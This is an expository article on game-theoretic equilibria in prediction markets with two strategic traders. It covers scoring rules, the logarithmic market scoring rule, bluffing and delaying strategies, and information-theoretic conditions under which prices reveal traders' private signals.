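# Prediction markets with two strategic traders: equilibria, and when prices gather what the traders know

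## The market, the traders and how they are paid

In a prediction market, people trade on an uncertain event so that the price can serve as a forecast. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a company that wants to know whether a product will launch on time. The company could let its employees trade a contract worth 1 dollar if the launch meets the planned date and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.70 would then mean a 70% chance of an on-time launch. Managers, developers and assistants have different pieces of evidence, and the company hopes that their trading will make the price reflect all of it.

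Whether prices gather what the traders know depends on how they play. A trader who will get another chance to trade may earn more by withholding information, or by pushing the price the wrong way and later profiting from those who followed. Theorists study the problem in its smallest form, with one event and two traders. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues note in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) that the results of strategic play have been hard to describe even in this case.

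In the standard model, the event has a finite number of possible outcomes, usually just yes and no. The traders, Alice and Bob, each hold a signal, which is a private piece of evidence from a finite set of possibilities. For instance, Alice may have heard that a test failed, and Bob that a supplier is running late. Before either of them sees a signal, they agree on the probability of every combination of outcome and signals. This agreement is the common prior, and the joint distribution is the information structure. Alice does not know Bob's signal, but she can use her own to work out how likely each of his possible signals is, and Bob knows that she can. Both traders update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about how much money they make on average.

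These are strong assumptions, since nobody at a real company could write down the joint distribution. But they simplify the problem, because any disagreement between Alice and Bob about the event comes from their signals alone, not from temperament or differing world views.

### Why somebody has to subsidise the trading

Because Alice and Bob share a prior, neither could expect to profit if they could only bet against each other, however good their private information. A bet moves money from one to the other, so their expected gains under that prior add up to zero. Neither would follow a strategy that loses on average, so both expected gains must be zero.

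Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a much more general version, called the no-trade theorem. It covers traders who dislike risk as well as risk-neutral ones, and it holds however the market is organised. It assumes that the traders have no reason to trade besides their private information, such as a need for insurance, and that they agree on how likely each signal is under each outcome. It also assumes it is common knowledge that both sides accept the deal, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, private information cannot lead them to any trade from which either one strictly gains.

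In the worked example, a clue numbered 1 to 5 bears on a yes-or-no event, and each trader has only partial information about the number.

| Clue | Chance of this clue and yes | Chance of this clue and no | Alice learns | Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
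| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. Alice has learned "3 or 4" and puts the chance of yes at two thirds. Bob has learned "2 or 3" and puts the chance of no at two thirds. On these estimates, each expects to profit from an even one-dollar bet with Alice on yes.

Now suppose Alice and Bob each consider why the other is willing to bet. If Bob had learned "1", he would refuse, because yes would be 80% likely. So if Alice learned "1 or 2" and Bob is willing, she can conclude that the clue is 2, where no is three times as likely as yes, and she should refuse. She should obviously also refuse if she learned "5". Bob can follow her reasoning. If he learned "4 or 5" and Alice is willing, the clue must be 4, which is bad for him, so he refuses too. The bet now goes ahead only when the clue is 3, where the two outcomes are equally likely. Neither then expects to gain, so either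 would refuse if even slightly averse to risk.

Milgrom and Stokey also showed that prices can move to reflect everyone's information even though nobody trades. It is less clear how the information would get into the prices, which they left to models of price formation. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a blog post, objects that their assumptions make such a model redundant, since every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. The objection seems fair. One attraction of the market described below is its explicit process for setting the price, which stays where the last trader left it.

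There are two usual ways to get rational people trading again. Finance theorists add uninformed traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the event and whose losses pay for the informed traders' profits. Exchanges that only match buyers with sellers need traders like these. Alternatively, an operator who wants the forecast can subsidize the market. Chen and colleagues point out that this subsidy gives even a lone trader a reason to reveal information, which no exchange without a market maker can do.

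### Paying for one forecast

Suppose first that the operator consults only Alice. She reports a probability *r* for yes, and after the event resolves, the operator pays her an amount equal to the probability she gave to the actual outcome, which is *r* if yes and 1 − *r* if no. If Alice believes the probability of yes is 0.70, her expected pay is 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.4*r*, so she maximizes it by reporting 1 instead of 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that this linear score is intuitively appealing but rewards dishonest forecasts.

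A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which no report earns more, on average, than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less. Two examples do most of the work in this field:

- The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With belief *p* and report *r*, the expected score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at *r* = *p*.
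- The quadratic rule pays twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, reporting *r* when one believes *p* costs 2(*p* − *r*)² on average.

The expected score function, G, gives the average score of a forecaster who believes *p* and reports it honestly. For the logarithmic rule, G(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is −0.693 at *p* = 0.50, −0.611 at 0.70 and 0 at certainty. For the quadratic rule, G(*p*) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.50, 0.58 and 1 at the same points. Both curves are convex, sagging in the middle and rising towards the ends. Every strictly proper scoring rule has a strictly convex G, and every strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule.

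*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) presents the proof as a picture. The curve G is drawn over the probabilities from 0 to 1, with a straight line touching it at the report *r*. The forecaster is paid the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes *p* expects the line's height at *p*. A convex curve never dips below a line that touches it, so the forecaster can expect at most G(*p*), and gets this by reporting *p*. The gap between the curve and the line at *p*, called a Bregman divergence, is how much the forecaster loses on average by reporting *r* instead. To prove the converse, note that the expected pay for any fixed report is a straight line in *p*. Under a proper rule, G is the highest of these lines at each point, so it is convex.

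Convexity also means that more evidence never lowers a forecaster's expected score. The forecaster's possible beliefs after a signal average out to the belief before it, and the average height of a convex curve at the new beliefs is at least its height at the old one.

### From one forecast to a market

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turned scoring rules into markets with one change. The operator posts a starting probability. Anyone may then replace the current forecast with a new one, on condition that they pay the score of the forecast they replace and collect the score of their own. A trader's payoff is therefore

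S(new, outcome) − S(old, outcome),

which is positive if the change brought the forecast closer to what happened and negative if it did not. This is a market scoring rule. In the logarithmic version, the LMSR, the payoff is *b* ln(new/old), where new and old are the probabilities of the outcome that actually occurred and *b* is a number that sets the stakes. By 2010 the LMSR had become the usual choice for automated prediction markets, with Microsoft and Yahoo! among the companies using it, according to Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*.

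Take *b* = 100 dollars and a price of 0.50, and let Alice believe 0.70. Her options, in dollars, include these:

| She moves the price from 0.50 to | Payoff if yes | Payoff if no | Expected payoff at her belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +18.23 | −22.31 | +6.07 |
| 0.70 | +33.65 | −51.08 | +8.23 |
| 0.80 | +47.00 | −91.63 | +5.41 |
| 0.90 | +58.78 | −160.94 | −7.14 |

She does best by moving the price to her belief. Her expected gain of 8.23 is 0.70 × 33.65 − 0.30 × 51.08. A trader who moves the price to their true belief expects to gain *b* times the sum, over all outcomes, of new × ln(new/old). That sum is called the relative entropy of the new forecast with respect to the old, written D(new||old), so the expected gain is *b* D(new||old). It is zero when the two forecasts are the same and positive otherwise.

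The LMSR can also run as a market in shares, which most people would rather buy than edit a probability. The operator sells yes-shares, each worth 1 dollar if the event happens, and no-shares, each worth 1 dollar if it doesn't. Let Y and N be the numbers of each that traders hold, and let C = *b* ln(e^(Y/*b*) + e^(N/*b*)). A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases C. The price of a yes-share is e^(Y/*b*) / (e^(Y/*b*) + e^(N/*b*)), and the prices of a yes-share and a no-share add up to 1.

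Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, state that this market is equivalent to the one with reported probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the price confirms this, since it gives *b* ln(price of yes) = Y − C. When someone buys yes-shares, the score for yes therefore rises by the number of shares bought minus the money paid, which is the buyer's profit if the event happens. The same holds for no. In the example, Alice buys 84.73 yes-shares for 51.08 dollars, about 60 cents each, because the price climbs from 50 to 70 cents while she buys. If the event happens, she makes 84.73 − 51.08 = 33.65 dollars, as in the table. If it doesn't, she loses the 51.08 dollars.

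Bob now moves the price from 0.70 to 0.90. If the event happens, he makes 25.13, which brings his and Alice's combined payoff to 58.78. If it doesn't happen, he loses 109.86, and their combined loss is 160.94. Both totals match the last row of the table, which gives the payoffs of a single trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90 in one step. The price in the middle cancels because Bob pays the score that Alice collects. However many trades there are, their payoffs add up to S(last price, outcome) − S(first price, outcome).

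The operator's loss therefore depends only on where the price starts and where it ends, however many people trade. The loss is largest when the final forecast gives the true outcome probability 1. If there are *n* outcomes and each starts at 1/*n*, this maximum loss is *b* log *n* (a natural logarithm), or 69.31 dollars for a yes-or-no event with *b* = 100. An uneven start raises the maximum. If yes starts at 0.10, with *b* still 100, and the traders correctly become certain of it, the operator loses 230.26 dollars. Choosing *b* is a compromise, which Chen and Pennock call more art than science. With a small *b*, a modest purchase moves the price a lot, while with a large *b* the price moves little and the operator may lose more.

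### What a signal is worth, in bits

Many of the results about strategic traders use a link between the logarithmic rule and information theory. Apart from the unit, G for this rule is entropy with a minus sign. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a forecast leaves, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. It is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all outcomes, where *p* is each outcome's probability. A 50% forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70% forecast 0.88 bits, and a certain forecast 0 bits.

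Relative entropy, D(new||old), can also be measured in bits. It is the average loss in logarithmic score from keeping the old forecast when the new one is right. For a move from 0.50 to 0.70, it is 0.119 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning a signal reduces the entropy of the event.

Consider a small information structure in which the event has a prior probability of 0.50. Alice and Bob each get a signal, "high" or "low", that points to the right outcome 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Whichever signal Alice gets, the event's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88, so the mutual information between her signal and the event is 0.119 bits. With *b* = 100, one bit is worth 100 × ln 2 = 69.31 dollars, so her signal is worth 8.23 dollars, the same amount as before. The operator is in effect buying information at a fixed price per bit. Both signals together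 carry 0.219 bits, worth 15.17 dollars. If Alice trades first and both trade honestly, Bob earns the remaining 6.94 dollars on average.

Operators can budget in the same way. Hanson showed that if the operator starts the price at their own belief and the traders end up certain of the truth, the expected cost is *b* times the entropy of the starting forecast. For the market that opens at 0.10, the expected cost is 32.51 dollars, compared with a worst case of 230.26 dollars.

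### Why one trade is honest and two may not be

A trader who trades only once maximizes their expected payoff by moving the price to their true belief. The payoff is S(new, outcome) − S(old, outcome), and the trader cannot change the second term because the old price was set before they arrived. Since the scoring rule is strictly proper, only the true belief maximizes the expected value of the first term. This holds however earlier traders behaved, because the trader's belief already takes into account any information in earlier prices. The same argument applies to the last trade of someone who has traded before, because that trade cannot change their earlier payoffs.

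Now let Alice trade, then Bob, then Alice again, in what is called the three-trade game. Writing p₀ for the starting price and p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the prices after each trade, and leaving out the outcome, Alice's total payoff is

[S(p₁) − S(p₀)] + [S(p₃) − S(p₂)].

At the end she replaces p₂, the price Bob chose after seeing her first price, p₁. So she now partly controls a term that the proof treated as fixed. If a misleading p₁ moves Bob's forecast away from the truth, she can be paid for moving the price back.

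How much she gains depends on how Bob interprets her prices, and a sensible Bob will take into account what she is likely to do when he does so. Game theorists therefore look for strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other, and for this game they usually use the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, define it as a set of strategies and beliefs in which each trader's strategy is optimal at every stage given their beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies.

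In a candidate equilibrium with the 70% signals, Alice moves the price to 0.70 if her signal is high and to 0.30 if it is low. Bob takes 0.70 to mean that her signal is high and 0.30 to mean that it is low, which is consistent with her strategy. He trades only once, so he does best by trading honestly. He moves the price to 0.84 if both signals are high, to 0.16 if both are low and to 0.50 if they differ. Alice then has nothing to add, and her expected total payoff is 8.23.

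With these signals, she does worse by bluffing than by trading honestly. Suppose her signal is high and she bluffs by moving the price to 0.30. That trade loses 25.66 on average. Bob takes her signal for low, so he stops at 0.50 when he should have gone to 0.84, or at 0.16 when he should have gone to 0.50. Correcting him earns her 28.73 on average, which brings her total to 3.06. If she were honest, her second trade would earn nothing, but her first would do 33.89 better than it does with the bluff.

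Alice might also choose a price that the candidate strategy never uses, such as 0.60. Bob expected only 0.70 or 0.30, so Bayes' rule does not determine his belief, but the definition still requires him to have one. Suppose he gives her signal a three in four chance of being high, which is the chance at which her average belief would be 0.60. Alice then expects 7.90, again less than 8.23. If Bob interprets every price between 0.30 and 0.70 this way, and takes any higher price to mean a high signal and any lower price to mean a low one, no first price gives Alice a higher expected profit than the honest one. The same argument works for a low signal with the prices reversed, so the candidate satisfies the definition.

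Requiring optimal play at every stage also rules out empty threats. Anunrojwong and colleagues give an example in which Bob threatens to reveal nothing if Alice departs from the agreed strategy. Under a looser definition, which checks only that neither trader gains by changing strategy alone, this threat could keep Alice to the agreement, because Bob would never have to carry it out. But Alice knows that if Bob faced an unexpected price, he would earn more by moving it to his own belief.

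## The three-trade game and what Alice has to decide

A full strategy for the three-trade game specifies Alice's first price for each signal she might hold, her last price for every pair of earlier prices she might see, and Bob's price for each combination of his own signal and Alice's first move. Working backwards from the end determines all of these choices except how Alice trades the first time.

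### Working backwards

Bob's only trade and Alice's last one are honest, because neither can affect what the trader earns from any other trade. Alice bases her last trade on her own signal and whatever she can infer from Bob's price. Gao and colleagues write Bob's price as a weighted average. For each signal Alice might hold, Bob takes the probability of yes given that signal and his own, and weights it by how likely he thinks her signal is after her first trade. Neither trade involves any randomness, because under a strictly proper scoring rule each belief has exactly one best price.

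Alice may well randomize her first trade. Suppose again that the traders have the 70% signals, with *b* = 100 dollars and an opening price of 0.50. With a high signal, Alice moves the price to 0.60 three times out of four and to 0.40 otherwise, and with a low signal she does the reverse. This partly hides her signal from Bob, who knows her strategy but not which signal she has.

If Bob had no signal of his own, seeing a price of 0.60 would lead him to put the chance that Alice's signal is high at 75%. The two signals agree more often than not, so a high signal of his own raises this to 81%, and a low one reduces it to 68%. With a high signal, he sets the price at 0.81 × 0.84 + 0.19 × 0.50, or 0.78. With a low one, he sets it at 0.68 × 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.16, or 0.39. Alice can tell his signal from his price, so she sets the final price at 0.84 if both signals are high, 0.50 if they differ, and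 0.16 if both are low.

Gao and colleagues can describe an equilibrium by specifying only Alice's strategy for her first trade and Bob's belief after each price she might set. They don't need to specify what Alice would think after an unexpected price from Bob, because he has one best price whatever she thinks, and he always sets it.

### A fixed amount to divide

Alice and Bob together earn the score of the last price minus the score of the opening price, which the operator chose. If Alice can work out Bob's signal from his trade, the last price is the probability of yes given both signals, so their combined expected profit is the same whether she starts by trading honestly, bluffing or waiting. If the market opens at the prior, this profit equals the average of G at the fully informed price, minus G at the prior.

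For the 70% signals, the sum is 15.17 dollars, and the table shows how five first trades divide it when Bob knows Alice's strategy. The table lists the price Alice sets after a high signal. After a low signal, she sets one minus that price.

| Alice's first price with a high signal | Her first trade earns | Bob's trade earns | Her last trade earns | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 (honest) | 8.23 | 6.94 | 0 | 8.23 |
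| Always 0.60 (too cautious) | 6.07 | 9.10 | 0 | 6.07 |
| 0.60 three times in four, otherwise 0.40 (blurred) | 2.01 | 7.91 | 5.25 | 7.26 |
| Always 0.50 (delaying) | 0 | 8.23 | 6.94 | 6.94 |
| Always 0.30 (always bluffing) | −25.66 | 40.83 | 0 | −25.66 |

In every row, the profits from the three trades add up to 15.17, so Alice earns the most with whichever first trade leaves Bob the least. Bob's profit is easier to work with than Alice's, which has two parts that tend to move in opposite directions.

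The argument fails if Bob's price does not reveal his signal. *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an exclusive-or example, in which the event is that two fair coin flips differ. Gao and colleagues exclude such cases with a distinguishability condition, which requires in part that, for any given belief about Alice's signal, different signals lead Bob to different prices.

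The 70% signals pass this test. Bob always ends up between 0.50 and 0.84 with a high signal, and between 0.16 and 0.50 with a low one. These ranges meet only at 0.50. Both signals could lead him there only if the same first price made him certain that Alice's signal was the opposite of his, whichever signal he had, and no price can do that.

### If Bob does not know her strategy

The table assumes that Bob knows Alice's strategy. In a market he can only have expectations about it, and she might do better by surprising him. A theorem by Gao and colleagues lets us ignore most such surprises. If one strategy for her first trade earns Alice more on average than another, when Bob knows in each case which one she is using, then the less profitable strategy cannot be part of any perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

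Suppose, for example, that there were an equilibrium in which Alice delays and makes 6.94. Bob expects to find the price at 0.50, but Alice switches to honest trading and moves it to 0.70 or 0.30. If Bob understood what she was doing, he would make 6.94 and she would make 8.23. If he instead ignores her price and sets 0.70 when his own signal is high and 0.30 when it is low, his forecast is no more accurate, on average, than the one he replaced, so he earns nothing and Alice makes the whole 15.17 over her two trades.

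Bob could misread Alice in other ways, but he would never earn more than the 6.94 he makes by reading her correctly. The total is fixed, so Alice gets at least 8.23 by switching, whatever Bob believes. She would make only 6.94 by delaying, so she won't stick to that plan.

The general proof has the same steps. Let U(*s*, *t*) be Alice's average total when she plays *s* and Bob expects *t*. The theorem assumes that U(*s*, *s*) is greater than U(*t*, *t*). Gao and colleagues show that U(*s*, *t*) is at least as large as U(*s*, *s*), or in other words that Alice never loses on average when Bob misunderstands her. Together these give

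U(*s*, *t*) ≥ U(*s*, *s*) > U(*t*, *t*).

So if Bob expects *t*, Alice does better by playing *s*, and *t* is not an equilibrium strategy.

The first inequality is the main step in the argument, and it follows from the scoring rule. Given Alice's actual strategy, Bob earns the most on average if he derives his belief from that strategy by Bayes' rule, because no other forecast has a higher expected score than the correct one. If the correct price is *x* and a mistaken belief leads him to set *y*, this lowers his expected profit under the LMSR by *b* D(*x*||*y*). Alice gains the same amount on average, because she pays the score of his price when she replaces it at the end, and a worse forecast has a lower expected score. She can still infer his signal, since in equilibrium she knows how he interprets each price.

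The theorem compares averages over all of Alice's signals, but it still applies when she chooses her price after seeing one of them. If switching to *s* raises her average payoff, it must raise her expected payoff for at least one signal. Alice would switch when she holds that signal, so her original strategy can't be part of an equilibrium.

Suppose that, in the honest equilibrium, Alice has a high signal but bluffs by moving the price to 0.30. If Bob knew that she was bluffing, he would make 40.83. He believes her signal is low, so he makes only 12.11, and the difference of 28.73 goes to Alice. She gains that much compared with making the same trade when Bob sees through it, but the bluff still earns her no more than trading honestly would.

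Anunrojwong and colleagues extend the argument to any strictly proper scoring rule, since it requires only that the total payoff is fixed and that Bob can't profit from being wrong. Alice therefore loses nothing in equilibrium if Bob knows her strategy but not her signal. Similarly, in two-player games like poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can announce an optimal strategy without being worse off.

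This depends heavily on Bob correctly anticipating what Alice will do. If he kept expecting her to delay and ignoring her price, she could take the full 15.17 in every market. The theorem covers traders who know what to expect from each other, and inexperienced traders may not.

It also only rules out candidates. If one strategy earns Alice more than any other when Bob knows which one she is using, no other strategy can be an equilibrium strategy. But Alice might still gain by deviating from it to a price Bob doesn't expect, if he misreads that price badly enough. Proving that the remaining strategy is an equilibrium requires finding beliefs for Bob, after each unexpected price, that leave her no such gain. That can be difficult, and for the general case Anunrojwong and colleagues prove only that an approximate equilibrium exists.

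### Her first price must be right on average

The theorem rules out two more rows of the table. If Alice always shades her price to 0.60 with a high signal, anyone who knows her strategy can infer from 0.60 that the price should be 0.70. Bob can then move the price from 0.60 to 0.70 without looking at his own signal, which earns him 2.16 on average. If she always bluffs, he can infer from 0.30 that the price should be 0.70, and correcting it earns him 33.89.

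Chen and colleagues call the general requirement the consistency condition. For every price *x* that Alice sets in equilibrium, the probability of yes given that she set *x* must equal *x*.

To prove it, let *q* be the probability of yes given that Alice set *x*, and suppose that *q* and *x* differ. Bob's trade can be split into two steps, first from *x* to *q* and then from *q* to his own belief. Splitting it doesn't change his payoff, because the score at *q* cancels. The first step earns him *b* D(*q*||*x*) on average, which is positive. The second earns him at least as much as he would have made if Alice had set *q* herself. It may earn more if two of her prices correct to the same *q*, since Bob then learns something from which one she chose. So if Alice replaced each inconsistent price with the corrected one, and Bob knew she had, he would earn less and she would earn more. By the elimination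 theorem, the inconsistent strategy cannot be part of an equilibrium.

The condition applies even if Alice wants to reveal nothing. Suppose the operator opens the market at 0.40, although the traders' prior is 0.50. If Alice left the price alone, Bob could earn 2.04 by moving it to 0.50. She should therefore move it to 0.50 herself and keep her signal for later. She should leave the price alone only if it already equals the prior.

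Alice can still bluff. When she blurs her signal, she sometimes bluffs by setting 0.60 with a low signal. But she sets it three times as often with a high signal, and overall the event happens in 60% of the cases where she sets 0.60. If she bluffed at a price that she never used with a high signal, Bob would know that her signal was low. In equilibrium, she therefore has to bluff at random, and at prices that she also sets with other signals.

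This is fairly good news for the operator. In equilibrium, Alice's first price may contain less information than she has, but it isn't biased in either direction, so an outsider who sees only that price can take it at face value.

### Choosing how much to reveal

Since the price must match what it reveals, Alice doesn't choose the price and the information separately. Anunrojwong and colleagues describe her first trade as a signalling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of her sending each message for each signal she may hold. The price is then the probability of yes given the message. From here on, S stands for this message instead of a score, A and B for Alice's and Bob's signals, and E for the event. The blurred strategy lies between trading honestly, where S is the same as A, and delaying, where S is independent of A.

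Under the LMSR, Bob's average profit in each scheme is the conditional mutual information I(B;E|S), the average reduction in uncertainty about the event E from learning Bob's signal B when S is already known. Bob finds the price at the probability of yes given S and moves it to the probability given S and B. The expected logarithmic score is negative entropy, so his average profit is the entropy of E given S minus its entropy given both S and B.

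Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove that the expected payment for any trade that reveals information honestly is the information it adds to what was already public. The three trades therefore earn I(S;E), I(B;E|S) and I(A;E|S,B). These add up to the same fixed total as before, I(A,B;E), which is all the information in the two signals. For the 70% signals, it is 0.219 bits. At 69.31 dollars per bit, the amounts in the blurred row, for example, correspond to 0.029, 0.114 and 0.076 bits.

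Bob's share can be broken down further with the chain rule for mutual information. By this rule, what two things jointly tell about a third is what one of them tells alone, plus what the other adds once the first is known. Applied to what E and S together tell about Bob's signal, in either order, it gives

I(B;E,S) = I(B;S) + I(B;E|S),

I(B;E,S) = I(B;E) + I(B;S|E).

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides are equal, and therefore

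I(B;E|S) = I(B;E) + I(B;S|E) − I(B;S).

The term I(B;E) is the information that Bob's signal alone gives about the event. Bob earns this amount if Alice reveals nothing, and she cannot change it. It is 8.23 dollars in the running example.

The term I(B;S) measures how much can be learned about Bob's signal from Alice's message. It reduces his profit because the market doesn't pay him for what people can already guess about his signal from her price. When Alice reveals a 70% signal honestly, the chance of guessing Bob's signal correctly rises from 50% to 58%, which is how often the two signals agree. That is 0.019 bits, or 1.29 dollars, and it lowers his profit from 8.23 to 6.94 dollars. Her blurred message raises the chance only to 54%, which costs him 0.32 dollars.

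The term I(B;S|E) measures how far Alice's message and Bob's signal are still related once the outcome is known. It adds to Bob's profit, and it is large when each signal makes the other more informative about the event. Suppose that Alice and Bob each see one of two independent fair coin flips, and the event is that both coins land heads. If the event does not happen and Alice's coin is heads, Bob's must be tails, so knowing the outcome makes the coins related. Bob's signal is worth 21.58 dollars on average if Alice reveals nothing. If she reveals her coin, his signal is worthless when hers is tails but decides the event when hers is heads, and its average value rises to 34.66 dollars. The increase of 13.08 dollars is I(B;S|E).

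This breakdown is specific to the logarithmic rule. It relies on mutual information being symmetric, meaning that Bob's signal carries as much information about the event as the event carries about his signal. Kong and Schoenebeck warn that the corresponding measures for other scoring rules may not be symmetric.

When Alice reveals more, I(B;S) and I(B;S|E) each rise or stay the same, so she has to weigh how much of Bob's news she takes away against how much she helps him use the rest. She doesn't need to make this comparison in two classes of information structure. If the signals are conditionally independent given E, I(B;S|E) is zero whatever she reveals, so revealing more can only hurt Bob. Revealing more can only help him if the signals are independent, because I(B;S) is then zero.

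## Signals that lead traders to reveal at once

Chen and colleagues illustrate conditionally independent signals with a batch of products made from either good or poor materials. A product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are poor. Alice and Bob have each bought one. People can bet in a market on whether the materials are poor, and a later test will settle the question.

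Suppose poor and good materials are equally likely at the start. The chance that Bob's product breaks is then 5.5%. If Alice's product breaks, this rises to 9.2%, because the materials are probably poor. But the two signals are related only through the event, which is whether the materials are poor. If Alice already knew that they were poor, she would put the chance that Bob's product breaks at 10% whatever happened to her own.

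This pattern suits events that are already decided but still unknown, where the truth produces the evidence. But the condition is demanding. If Alice and Bob kept their products in the same damp cellar, both might break for reasons unrelated to the materials, and their signals would then be related even if the quality were known. A similar problem arises when traders read the same news.

When the condition holds, Bob can easily combine his evidence with Alice's. A broken product is ten times as likely with poor materials as with good ones, so seeing one multiplies the odds of poor materials by 10. Seeing an intact one multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or 0.91. If Alice's product breaks, she raises the odds from 1 to 10, a price of 0.909. If Bob's is intact, he multiplies her odds by 0.91 and sets a price of 0.901. Her honest price is as useful to him as her signal, and Chen, Reeves and colleagues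 point out in an earlier paper, *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, that he can combine the evidence this way without knowing how accurate her signal is.

### Why honest trading leaves Bob the least

With conditionally independent signals, the term I(B;S|E) drops out of Bob's average profit under the LMSR, because Alice's message S depends only on her own signal, A, and perhaps some randomness. That leaves

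Bob's profit = I(B;E) − I(B;S).

To leave him as little as possible, Alice wants the message that is most informative about his signal. No message can be more informative than A. To prove this, apply the chain rule to what A and S together tell about B, in both orders:

I(B;A,S) = I(B;A) + I(B;S|A),

I(B;A,S) = I(B;S) + I(B;A|S).

The term I(B;S|A) is zero because anything in S that does not come from A is random noise. So I(B;S) equals I(B;A) − I(B;A|S), which is at most I(B;A). Alice reaches this maximum by setting her honest price, which reveals her whole signal.

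Chen and colleagues write the same result in terms of entropy. Bob's profit equals the uncertainty about his signal that remains after Alice's price, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the outcome were known.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that Alice gains nothing by holding back information when the traders' signals are conditionally independent. If she reveals S at first and the rest after Bob trades, she earns I(S;E) + I(A;E|S,B). Bob's trade cannot increase the value of what she held back, so the second term is at most I(A;E|S), which she could have earned by revealing everything before he traded.

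### Two signals that are right 80% of the time

Suppose an event has even odds, and Alice and Bob each have a signal that is right with probability 0.8, with independent errors. Both signals are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.941. When they disagree, the probability of the event remains 0.5.

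| Evidence in the price | Probability of yes | How often | Entropy left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Always | 1 |
| One signal | 0.80 or 0.20 | Always | 0.7219 |
| Two signals that agree | 0.941 or 0.059 | 68% | 0.3228 |
| Two signals that disagree | 0.50 | 32% | 1 |

Once the price reflects both signals, the average entropy is 0.68 × 0.3228 + 0.32 × 1, or 0.5395 bits. The traders together earn 1 − 0.5395, or about 0.461 bits, which is 31.92 dollars with *b* = 100. If Alice trades honestly at once, she earns 1 − 0.7219, or 0.278 bits (19.27 dollars). If she waits, Bob earns that amount and she gets the remaining 0.7219 − 0.5395, or 0.182 bits (12.65 dollars).

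The difference of 0.096 bits is I(A;B), the information that each signal carries about the other. Alice always earns I(A;B) less by waiting when the signals are conditionally independent and the market opens at the prior. The loss can be tiny when one signal gives little information about the other, as in the product example, where breakages are rare. With even odds, she earns 2.24 dollars there by trading at once and 2.18 by waiting. Trading at once is still her best choice, but a trader with even a small reason to wait might well do so.

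### Choosing who trades first

Chen and colleagues also study a simpler game, in which Alice and Bob trade only once each. Alice sees her signal and then decides which of them goes first. Both trade honestly when their turn comes, since neither will trade again.

With conditionally independent signals, there is an equilibrium in which Alice goes first whatever her signal is. Suppose the market opens at the prior, and that Bob would infer nothing if she let him go first. Let *g* be the prior probability of the signal that Bob turns out to have, and *f* its probability given Alice's signal. Alice's signal multiplies the probability of the true outcome by some factor, and by Bayes' rule this factor is *f*/*g* times as large when she goes first as when Bob's signal is already in the price. Going second therefore earns her *b* ln(*f*/*g*) less than going first. Averaged over Bob's possible signals,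 given hers, the difference is *b* D(*f*||*g*), which is never negative, so she can't expect to gain by waiting. With the 80% signals, *f* is 0.68 for a signal that matches hers and 0.32 for one that doesn't, while *g* is 0.50 for both. The average is 6.63 dollars, the cost of waiting in the previous example.

With independent signals, Alice lets Bob go first. In the earlier example of two fair coins, the event is that both land heads, and the market opens at the prior of 0.25. If Alice has heads and goes first, she moves the price to 0.50 and expects to earn 14.38 dollars. If she goes second, Bob has already moved the price to 0.50 or 0. From 0.50 she can move it to 1 and earn 69.31, and from 0 there is nothing left to earn, so she expects 34.66. If she has tails, she expects 28.77 from going first and 34.66 from going second.

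The general proof uses the fact that Alice's signal does not change what she expects Bob's signal to be. So the move she would make before him is the average of the moves she might make after him. Relative entropy is convex, so that average move earns no more than the separate moves earn on average.

This second result holds only if the market opens at the prior. If the operator opened the coin market at 0.90, whoever traded first would earn 119.09 dollars on average just by bringing the price down to 0.25, and Alice would want to go first. With conditionally independent signals, she goes first at any opening price.

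### The only equilibrium

The elimination theorem leaves open whether Alice could gain in the three-trade game by setting a price that Bob doesn't expect. The choice-of-order game also settles this question. Chen and colleagues give Bob the same kind of beliefs as in the example with 70% signals. He takes at face value any price between the lowest and highest that an honest Alice might set, and treats a price outside that range as if it were the nearer end of the range.

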